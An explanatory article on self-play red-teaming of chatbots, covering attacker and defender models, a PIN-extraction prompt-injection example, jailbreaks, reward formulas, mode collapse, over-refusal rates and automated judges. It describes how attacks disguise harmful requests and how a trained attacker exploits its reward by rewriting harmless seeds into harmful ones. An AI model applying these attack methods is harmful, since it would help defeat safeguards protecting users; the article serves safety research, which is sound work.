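# Real-time self-play testing of chatbot safeguards

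## What is self-play testing of chatbot safeguards?

Self-play testing is a method for finding and fixing weaknesses in a chatbot. One AI model, the attacker, repeatedly writes hostile messages to the chatbot, which is called the defender. The defender answers, a judge scores the exchange, and training adjusts both models based on the score. The judge may be a third model, a written rubric or a short program. Researchers call the hostile messages "adversarial prompts" or "attacks", and they call a harmless answer a "safe response".

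In a harmless example of a single round, a developer gives the chatbot a PIN and tells it never to reveal the number. The attacker writes a message meant to extract the PIN, perhaps by posing as somebody entitled to know it. The chatbot replies, and a few lines of code search the reply for the PIN to determine who won. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, then changes both models slightly before the next round. If the chatbot revealed the PIN, the attacker becomes more likely to write similar messages. If it didn't, the chatbot becomes more likely to give similar replies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used PIN-keeping tasks of this kind to train an attacker at OpenAI. Such tasks are convenient because the result is indisputable, but most of what developers want a chatbot to withhold is much harder to score.

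### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A safeguard is anything that stops a chatbot from giving harmful help, and a commercial chatbot usually has several. Its developer trains the model to refuse some requests. Separate models called classifiers screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies, labelling them as harmful or harmless. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this combination "defence-in-depth" because one layer limits the damage when another fails. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual image for it, a stack of Swiss cheese slices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

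Developers keep adding layers of safeguards. For example, Anthropic now has its Claude models write a short safety assessment of each conversation right after replying. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on the model Claude Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 1% of the rest. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so the share of truly harmful conversations that the assessments catch could be higher or lower than 78%.

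Because there are so many layers, it matters which ones a test targets. A filter may still block an attack that gets past the model's own training. Wallace and colleagues note that one of their evaluations overstates what a real attacker would achieve, because they ran it without the defences that surround the model in the product.

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. People did most of the early work by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first efforts, on models of three sizes and four types. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to break as they grew. The other types, including one that was only given a written instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, showed no such trend.

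Red teamers distinguish two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a message that gets a chatbot to give help its rules forbid, such as advice on making a weapon. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The attack in the PIN round is a prompt injection, because the PIN is harmless and the chatbot's only fault in revealing it is obeying the wrong party. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when it is in the user's message and indirect when it is in third-party material, such as a web page or email that the model reads during a task.

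Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim. A model that finds a planted instruction in an email should ignore it and finish the user's task, because abandoning the task would fail the person the safeguard is meant to protect. Attackers can also target the safeguards themselves. Anthropic reports that government red teamers found prompt-injection weaknesses in its early classifiers, which it then patched.

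### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The standard measure of all this is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. If the verdict J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over N attacks

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N.

Researchers calculate attack success rates differently. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of successful attack samples by the total number of test samples. Wallace and colleagues count the test cases in which at least one attack succeeds in one experiment, and average over attempts in another. These last two measures can give very different results. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with 100 tries per test case will then succeed at least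 once in about 63% of cases (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Both 1% and 63% can therefore be correct attack success rates for the same chatbot and attacker.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of these figures to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Collecting more data would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers estimate different quantities.

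A chatbot's attack success rate should be reported alongside its rate of over-refusal, meaning how often it refuses harmless requests. A chatbot can get an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, which makes it useless, and can avoid over-refusal entirely by doing whatever anybody asks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming for universal jailbreaks (attack strategies that work across many requests), but was impractical because it refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing power. Anthropic rebuilt it, and the updated version raised refusals by 0.38%.

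Considering both resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests can change which defender looks better. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compares its defenders with those trained by a rival method, AdvGame. The two methods' defenders resisted attacks about equally well on two of four attack benchmarks, and AdvGame's resisted more on the other two. But the paper's own defenders complied more often with the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark, many of which sound alarming. Which defender is preferable depends on what the chatbot is for, and somebody has to decide that before looking at the scores.

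### From fixed lists to self-play

Three different procedures yield an attack success rate, and they are easily confused. The simplest is to replay a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic did this with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which it tried on a chatbot with the classifiers and on one without them. A fixed list is easy to rerun and allows every chatbot to be tested on the same attacks, but the attacks don't change in response to the chatbot's answers. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data can learn its particular patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Their own tests provide a small example. GPT-5.6 resisted a stored set of human-written injections, but GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts against the same model in the same kind of scenario.

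The next step up is an adaptive attacker against an unchanging defender, the setup in which automated testing of language models first developed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one language model to test another. The attacker generated questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, served as the attacker, and the target chatbot was built on it too.

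The attacker was asked only for a list of questions to put to someone, and it produced half a million. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, which yielded 18,444 failures without anyone searching by hand. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries, so the attacker was finding failures with kinds of questions that people had mostly not tried.

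Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for success, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". This narrowing to a few kinds of attack is called mode collapse, and it makes a high success rate a poor guide to how many weaknesses a chatbot has. Stronger penalties kept more variety but produced fewer successes. At the strongest penalty they tried, the questions were about as difficult and as diverse as those the paid humans had written. Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to manual testing, and warned that a flawed classifier would miss whole kinds of failure.

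The defender never changed in this experiment. The failures suggested repairs, such as removing certain examples from the training data, but the procedure did not include making those repairs or testing whether the attacker could get around them.

In self-play proper, both sides learn. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argued that training against an unchanging defender was a cause of mode collapse. An attacker facing a fixed target optimises a fixed measure of success, and will sooner or later exploit that measure. In the paper's example, 54.7% of an attacker's questions were about stealing and another 23.1% were about killing. The paper instead treated red teaming as a game between several agents. Attackers and defenders converse over multiple turns and adjust to each other, and a population of attackers stands in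 for human testers with different backgrounds. Training aims to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The earlier learning methods in the paper's comparison table had each trained either the attacker or the defender, but not both.

A month later, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, published a plainer version from Meta, with attack and repair alternating in rounds. They wanted to spare the dozens to hundreds of human annotators that red teaming a large model then required. They started from about 2,400 hand-written attacks, 1,700 for training and 700 for evaluation, and two copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In each round:

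1. The attacker writes new attacks that resemble its earlier successes.
2. The defender answers them.
3. Two scoring models rate every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Attacks that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker. Answers that pass both thresholds become training data for the defender.

The helpfulness threshold filters out answers that are safe but unhelpful. When asked for a tweet built on an offensive stereotype, the defender objected and declined. That answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the selection rule rejected it. When asked about dodging taxes, the defender pointed out that this is illegal and then described legal ways to save money. The rule kept that answer, which scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

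After four rounds, the rate of rule-breaking answers had fallen by up to 84.7%, while helpfulness on ordinary requests had held steady. The model started with little safety training, which left plenty of room to improve. By the last round, safety had almost stopped changing, and Ge and colleagues had to sample several answers per attack to find enough new training material.

In MART, each model stays fixed while new material from the other side accumulates. Later work shortened this wait. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles and learns from each batch of exchanges as soon as it has produced them. Some researchers reserve the term self-play for that arrangement. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) defines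 it as instances of the same model attacking and defending. Others use the term more loosely, to include systems such as GPT-Red, which trained against a collection of separate defenders, and that of Tan and colleagues, which trains the judge as well. In all these systems, the opponent keeps changing during training.

Much confusion arises because one study can use more than one of the three procedures. Liu and colleagues train by self-play and then measure much of the result on public safety benchmarks, which are largely collections of prompts that other people had already written. A low attack success rate on these benchmarks shows how a self-play defender performs against old attacks. Researchers would have to run a separate test to learn how it performs against an opponent that adapts to it.

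### Two senses of "real time"

"Real time" can mean that attacker and defender learn together within one training run. Liu and colleagues call this "online" because the models generate attacks and answers during training, and the algorithm immediately uses them to update the model. This happens on the developer's computers before release, without involving the public. Once the run ends, the defender is an ordinary model with fixed weights, so it does not learn from later attacks.

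The phrase can also describe a defence that acts during a live conversation between a user and a chatbot. Anthropic built such a classifier after staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration had spent a year red teaming its models. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from innocent ones about energy or medicine, and the classifier checks live queries for them. A newer Anthropic system runs a check that takes very little compute on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Neither system needs an attacker model to run.

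Most self-play research concerns learning within a training run, so "real-time self-play" seldom means that two models compete during a live chat. Attacks from automated testing can still be used to train a live filter. Anthropic suggested, when it described its newer system, that automated red teaming could generate better training data for classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the human participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for breaking the company's biological-weapons classifiers.

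## How does one cycle of attack and defence work?

Self-RedTeam is a good example because one language model plays both attacker and defender, and the whole cycle fits into a single training loop. Liu and colleagues first released it in June 2025, with most of the experiments on one model. Their 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers five models and revises some headline figures. For example, the reported gain in attack diversity is now 17.8%, down from 21.8% in the first version.

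Each cycle has five steps:

1. The training program draws a seed, a short request that is either harmful or harmless.
2. The model, under instructions to play the attacker, rewrites the seed into a trickier message.
3. The same model, now under the defender's instructions, answers that message.
4. A judge labels the message and the reply, and a formula turns the labels into a score for each role.
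5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model using both scores, and the adjusted model plays the next round.

### The seed and the rewriting

The seeds are 26,000 requests from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Half are harmful, and the other half resemble them in form but have no bad intent. For example, one harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart is a request for one that reads public government files.

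The attacker should disguise a harmful seed while keeping its harmful purpose, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. Harmless seeds are needed because a defender that faced only harmful messages could win every round by refusing. Seeds also spread the attacks over many topics. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained had to generate its questions without seeds, which made it easier for it to settle on one subject.

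The attacker and defender both reason in writing before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Self-RedTeam hides this reasoning from the opponent, and the judge scores only the final answer. The attacker can therefore plan how to disguise its message without the defender reading the plan, and the defender can consider the purpose of a request before answering or refusing. The models did not use this format at first, so the reward includes a small bonus for using it correctly. They needed about 25 training steps to get the formatting error rate below 10%.

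### Turning labels into scores

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It classifies whether the attacker's message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Any mistake it makes directly affects the scores.

The defender gains an amount H if its reply is harmless and loses H if it is harmful. It also gains R if it refuses a harmful message or answers a harmless one, and loses R if it does the reverse. The attacker's score for the exchange is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues do not say how large H and R are, so the values used here, H = 2 and R = 1, are only illustrative.

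| Attacker's message | Defender's reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless refusal | H + R = +3 | −3 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | H − R = +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −H − R = −3 | +3 |
| Harmful | Refusal that still contains harmful material | −H + R = −1 | +1 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | H + R = +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | Harmless refusal (over-refusal) | H − R = +1 | −1 |
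| Harmless | Harmful answer | −H + R = −1 | +1 |
| Harmless | Refusal that still contains harmful material | −H − R = −3 | +3 |

The second row is a little odd because a reply that neither helps with the harm nor refuses scores less than a plain refusal. Ge and colleagues kept the reply that answered a question about dodging taxes with advice on saving money legally. Under Self-RedTeam's rule, that reply would get the full score only if the judge counted it as a refusal.

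Two more rewards don't depend on who wins the contest. Each role gains a fixed amount if it follows the required format and loses a fixed amount if it doesn't. The attacker also gains if the judge gives its rewritten message the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses if the label changes. Without this faithfulness reward, the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful message, and the defender would get no practice at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

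### Two exchanges, with numbers

Suppose the format and faithfulness rewards are 1 point each, and the seed is the request for a program that deletes government files. The attacker rewrites the request to make its purpose less obvious, and the judge still labels it harmful. The attacker therefore earns 2 points for format and faithfulness before the defender replies.

If the defender refuses, it scores 3 + 1 = +4, and the attacker scores −3 + 2 = −1. If the defender writes the program, it scores −3 + 1 = −2, and the attacker scores 3 + 2 = +5.

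The attacker rewrites the harmless seed about reading public files to sound alarming, and the judge still labels it harmless. If the defender helps, it scores +4 and the attacker scores −1. If the defender refuses, it scores 1 + 1 = +2 and the attacker scores −1 + 2 = +1. The attacker therefore gains from provoking an over-refusal, though much less than from drawing out harmful help.

These numbers imply a rule for a defender that is unsure what it is looking at. Let p be the probability that the message is harmful, and suppose that answering a harmful message always produces harmful help. Leaving out the format payment, refusing then earns H + R(2p − 1) on average and answering earns (H + R)(1 − 2p). Refusing is better whenever

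p > R / (H + 2R).

With H = 2 and R = 1, the defender does best by refusing anything with more than a 25% chance of being harmful. This threshold is below 50% for any H and R, so the reward always favours refusal somewhat. How much depends on the values of H and R, which the paper does not give.

### Updating the shared model

The algorithm first subtracts a penalty from each score for drifting from the starting model. It then subtracts the average score for the same role in the batch and divides by that role's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to do this separately for attacker and defender.

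In a batch made up of the four outcomes just described, ignoring the drift penalty, the defender scores +4 and −2 on the harmful seed and +4 and +2 on the harmless one. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. After the adjustment, the two good replies score +0.8, the harmful reply −1.6 and the over-refusal exactly 0. Training therefore makes the words of the good replies more likely and those of the harmful reply less likely, and leaves the over-refusal unchanged.

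If the model stops giving harmful help, the same four exchanges score +4, +4, +4 and +2. The over-refusal is now at −1.7, well below everything else in the batch. So a penalty for over-refusal can have little effect early in training and a large effect later, even though the reward hasn't changed.

The attacker's text goes through the same procedure, and both sets of adjustments change the same weights. Each update stays small because moving a word's probability past a set limit does nothing more to improve the training objective. A run lasts 300 steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for training the defender alone on a fixed list of attacks. The extra time goes to writing new attacks during training.

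Using one model for both roles saves memory, and Liu and colleagues also wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots. As a side effect, the attacker sometimes refuses to attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, 25% of a sample of the attacker's rewritten messages were refusals. The rate was at most 0.11% for Alibaba's three Qwen models, so Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing tendency to refuse. Training also leaves the defender able to write attacks. Liu and colleagues consider the danger minimal, but recommend that anyone releasing such a model use outside classifiers and restrict downloads.

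### What the training changed

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the standard Llama-3.1-8B, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama model, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They compared self-play with two simpler procedures. In attacker-only training, the attacker learns against a defender that never changes. In defender-only training, the defender learns from a fixed set of attacks.

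Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger one, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 35% to 15%. The main version of Self-RedTeam therefore mixes in 30,000 ordinary examples whose answers the starting model wrote, which brought the win rate back up to 36%.

The hardest test uses disguised harmful requests from a part of WildJailbreak that the training did not use. Its counterpart uses harmless requests that look suspicious. The table gives results for defender-only training and self-play, both with the ordinary examples mixed in.

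| Starting model | Harmful replies: before | Defender-only | Self-play | Harmless requests answered: before | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 54.7% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 19.2% | 98.4% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
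| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-play produced fewer harmful replies than defender-only training on all five models. It also produced more over-refusal on all five, so some of the gain may be extra caution. Extra caution can't fully explain the gain for Qwen2.5-14B, where harmful replies fell by another 13 percentage points and compliance fell by less than one. This is a bigger concern for the abliterated Llama model, whose compliance fell by nearly nine points.

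The advantage over defender-only training is also less consistent than this one test suggests. Liu and colleagues report nine measures of how Qwen2.5-7B handles harmful requests. With the ordinary examples mixed in, self-play did better on two, tied on two and did slightly worse on five. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it did better on eight of the nine. The WildJailbreak test also comes from the same dataset as the seeds, so one would expect this training to show its best results there.

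Scores from the training run are a poor guide to a defender's safety. With defender-only training, defenders quickly became almost perfect against the fixed attacks they were learning from, but they then gave more harmful replies than the self-play defenders on most of the benchmarks.

Hidden reasoning greatly reduced over-refusal on Llama. Without it, self-play cut the standard model's harmful replies to the disguised requests to 0.9%, but the model answered only 45% of the suspicious-looking harmless ones. With it, the model gave harmful replies to 14.4% of the disguised requests and answered 83% of the harmless ones. Neither version was trained on the ordinary examples. The Qwen models answered more than 90% of the harmless requests with or without hidden reasoning, so the benefit may depend on how ready the starting model is to refuse.

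Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of rewriting its inputs. That method resisted attacks better, but the Llama-3.1-8B model trained with it answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 95% for the self-play model.

A small test used an automated attacker that was more flexible than these fixed benchmarks. It planned its approach to 50 harmful goals and spread each attempt over three turns of conversation. Although self-play had used only single messages, it still cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 76% to 42%, which remains high. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

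### Where the 95% figure comes from

In her talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques, a senior author of Self-RedTeam, says the procedure reduces harmful outputs by "up to 95%" compared with models that have had standard safety training, while refusals rise by only 5%. By the end of the talk, she drops "up to" and describes the procedure as 95% safer.

The closest match in the paper's main results is Llama-3.1-8B. Its rate of harmful replies to undisguised harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a 95% cut. Its compliance with harmless requests that look suspicious fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, or about five percentage points. Both numbers are real, but the 95% applies to the easiest kind of harmful request to refuse, which the model was already refusing more than nine times out of ten.

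Self-play reduced harmful replies by less on disguised requests, which are the ones a chatbot needs help with. In the paper's comparison with other safety methods, it cut the same model's harmful replies by 72% on WildJailbreak, 66% on the disguised part of WildGuardTest and 47% on ready-made attacks from HarmBench. Compliance also fell more in that comparison, from 98.4% to 90.8%.

Jaques adds that general abilities did not degrade and sometimes improved. This is roughly true of knowledge tests but not of IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about things like format and length. IFEval scores fell by 6 to 9 points on the four models that began with standard safety training. Defender-only training lowered them by about as much, so the loss doesn't seem to come from self-play in particular.

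### Why attackers narrow, and what a moving defender does about it

Jaques's main argument for self-play is that an unchanging defender leads to mode collapse. Ma and colleagues made the same argument in 2023.

Suppose an attacker has two kinds of attack. One works 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the attacker starts by using them equally. Reinforcement learning makes whatever succeeds more common. A crude model of this multiplies each kind's share by e raised to its success rate, once per round, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. After t rounds, the ratio between the two is

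share of the first / share of the second = e^(0.2t).

The first kind makes up 88% of attacks after 10 rounds and 98% after 20. By then the overall success rate has risen from 50% to nearly 60%, but the second kind has almost vanished from the results, even though the weakness behind it remains and it would still work 40% of the time. The decline also reinforces itself, because training can't reward an attack that the attacker never tries, and at a share of 2%, about three in four batches of 16 attacks will contain none of the second kind.

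When the defender learns too, it sees mostly the first kind of attack, so it learns to resist that kind. If the first kind's success rate drops to 20%, the second kind succeeds more often and the ratio starts to shrink. Ten rounds at that rate would undo the change from the first ten. In Jaques's account, the defender patches each attack as soon as the attacker finds it, which forces the attacker to look elsewhere and eventually to cover the whole space of attacks. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every message safely, though a real training run may never reach that equilibrium.

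Liu and colleagues' measurements fit the first half of this account well. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from late in each kind of training into 35 known tactics. Wrapping the request in a detailed story accounted for 86% of the attacks from attacker-only training, while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 30%. The effective number of tactics, meaning the number of equally used tactics that would give the same entropy as the observed mix, was 1.9 for attacker-only training and 4.6 for self-play.

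In the attacker-only run, the attacker also developed another shortcut. The share of its messages that kept the seed's label fell to about 50%. Half the seeds were harmless, so this is what one would see if the attacker had begun turning nearly everything into a harmful request. That strategy scores better against a defender that never learns to refuse. With the illustrative numbers above, the attacker scores −1 when it faithfully rewrites a harmless seed and gets a helpful answer. Turning the same seed into a harmful request that the defender obeys scores +3, even after the penalty for unfaithfulness.

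Self-play attacks covered a narrow range, with five of the 35 listed tactics making up 99% of them. Self-play also raised diversity, measured by how much the attacks differ in meaning, by only about 4% over the untrained model. This suggests that most of the 17.8% diversity gap between the two trained attackers comes from attacker-only training losing variety, and that self-play adds little.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks are new, based on their perplexity under the untrained model, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It averaged 20 to 25, compared with 8.6 for the untrained model's own attacks. The paper's main text attributes the 8.6 to the attacker-only run, but its table shows that it belongs to the untrained model. The comparison therefore shows that training changed the attacks, but not that self-play changed them more than attacker-only training would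 have.

Other researchers have found that attacks can become less varied even when the defender changes too. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained both sides in alternation with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attack against others written for the same request. Attack diversity still tended to collapse, and two recent remedies did not prevent it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with different models. Over three runs, the trained attacker kept only 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's variety, while its success rate went up.

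A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tests the role of the defender by freezing it in one run and training it in another. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the attacker facing the frozen defender had kept 50% of its variety, while the one facing the trained defender had kept 89%. After 24 rounds, the advantage of self-play had nearly disappeared, with the figures at 52% and 55%. By then, well over three-quarters of the training attacks in both runs began with the same four words.

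The moving defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. One reason may be that it changed too slowly. Tava found that attacks resembling an earlier success worked about 13 percentage points more often than the rest. If the defender had been patching whatever worked, this advantage should have shrunk after each update, but it stayed about the same. Late in the run, more than half of all training attacks still succeeded. Each defender update drew on at most 64 successful attacks and took about 12 small steps, so a defender with more training might have done better. There was only one run of each kind, and the two runs had begun to differ before the first defender update, so chance could explain part of the early gap.

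In the two-attack example, the favourite's success rate has to fall below the alternative's while the attacker still tries the alternative now and then. Self-RedTeam's defender learns from every batch, which should help. Its attacker also works from varied seeds and earns a reward for staying faithful to them, whereas Tava's attacker earned a reward only for success. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences, so it isn't clear how much of the variety in Self-RedTeam's attacks comes from the changing defender alone.

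Wallace and colleagues used a single moving defender in their preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, and found that training against several made the attacks more varied. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically trains the defender on all the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker from scratch so that it doesn't carry old attack patterns into the next round.

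## Who decides whether an attack succeeded and the reply was right?

Both models in the cycle learn whatever the judge rewards, so the defender learns the judge's standard for a good reply. The people who write that standard usually work at the company that makes the chatbot, and they don't all agree on it.

### What counts as an ethical defence

A chatbot defends itself ethically if it refuses harmful requests, helps with harmless ones, and gives a safe partial answer when a request falls in between. Older safety training mostly left out the partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI added it. The company had trained its model o3 to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent. Given two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks, o3 answered one in full and refused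 the other.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider what the answer would contain. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and a "safe completion", which stays general and leaves out the details that would make it dangerous. One reward model scores the reply's safety, s, from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness, h, and the reward is

r = h × s.

In an example with made-up scores, a detailed and dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. A refusal that also directs the user to safety standards and a licensed professional might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, and earn 0.6.

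Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training on otherwise matched models, using 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers judged the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Other researchers reward partial help differently. Tan and colleagues give the defender 1 point for a safe and useful reply, 0 for a bare refusal and −1 for an unsafe reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Self-RedTeam gives its top score to a plain refusal of a harmful message.

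### Where people draw the line

OpenAI writes a policy for each category of harm, and its reward model scores replies against that policy. A reply about criminal wrongdoing violates the policy if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would make a harmful act materially easier. The chatbot may give a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work, but not specific, actionable guidance. If the user states a clear intent to do harm, the chatbot should refuse to give even the overview.

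A stricter developer could reasonably refuse to give anyone the overview. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, uses a five-level scale that counts "partial compliance" as harmful. That level covers replies that give some relevant information but include significant caveats or incomplete instructions. The car-theft overview could therefore be a correct reply under OpenAI's policy and count as a successful attack under the study's scale.

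The requests in a test can be just as debatable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Anyone who uses this set will count helpful answers to harmless requests as successful attacks.

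Even people working from the same guidelines can disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *JailMeter* (2026) gave three annotators a precise criterion for a successful jailbreak, and they reached a kappa of 0.86 on 100 replies. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues had two people label 200 replies under shared hazard guidelines, and their kappa was only 0.21. Lee and colleagues chose the replies partly by how automated judges had scored them, so their sample probably contained more borderline cases. A precise criterion makes annotators more consistent, but their agreement doesn't show that the criterion is right.

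### Five kinds of judge

A short program is the best judge of anything with an exact answer, such as whether a reply contains a PIN, but it is much worse at recognising harm. Early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword program and a GPT-4 judge with the majority vote of three experts. The program matched the vote 62% of the time and wrongly counted 53% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes. The GPT-4 judge matched it 92% of the time and wrongly counted 5%. Both missed 13% of the attacks that the experts judged successful.

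A trained classifier or reward model is fast enough, and uses little enough compute, to score every reply in a training run. It can also return a probability, which gives the learning model more information than a yes or no. But a classifier trained to spot harmful content may not check whether the reply did what the attacker wanted. Its mistakes can also be mostly of one kind. Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues tested, rated 30 of 267 harmful replies as safe with high confidence, but never rated a harmless reply as harmful with high confidence.

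A general-purpose model can instead apply a written rubric, which the developer can change without retraining the judge. Wallace and colleagues scored GPT-Red's jailbreaks this way, by how close the defender's reply came to a maximally harmful answer. Such judges recognise refusals well, but *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that they overrate replies in which the chatbot agrees to help and then provides no help.

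Judges can also compare two replies and choose the better one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons in its AdvGame method because models compare replies more reliably than they score them. The better of two replies may still be harmful, so measuring an attack success rate requires another judge.

A human can notice a harm that nobody thought to put in the rubric, and can object to the rubric itself. But there are too many replies for people to check them all. Each of Lee and colleagues' training runs produced 76,800 replies, and their two annotators labelled 200 in total.

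### How often model judges agree with people

On ordinary material, good model judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, had six annotators each check 30 replies against a rubric. The model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *DailySafe* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge everyday conversations that included images. In a manual audit of 300 conversations, the model's verdict matched the human one on safety in 89.7% of cases and on helpfulness in 88.0%. The auditors inspected the disagreements case by case, so their labels may not have been fully independent of the model's.

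Partial help is harder to judge than compliance or refusal. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person sorted 105 replies into categories and agreed with the automated judge on 69% of them. The judge matched 35 of the 38 replies the person labelled compliance and 18 of the 21 refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". With only one rater, some of these mismatches could be the person's mistakes. Even so, a judge like this would be poorly suited to training a chatbot to give safe completions, because it would often fail to recognise them.

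Attacks can make judging even harder by producing replies unlike those the judge learned from. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with five attack methods, four chatbots and 100 harmful requests. A first judge flagged replies as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. On a balanced sample where guessing would score 50%, four other well-known judges averaged between 50% and 60%.

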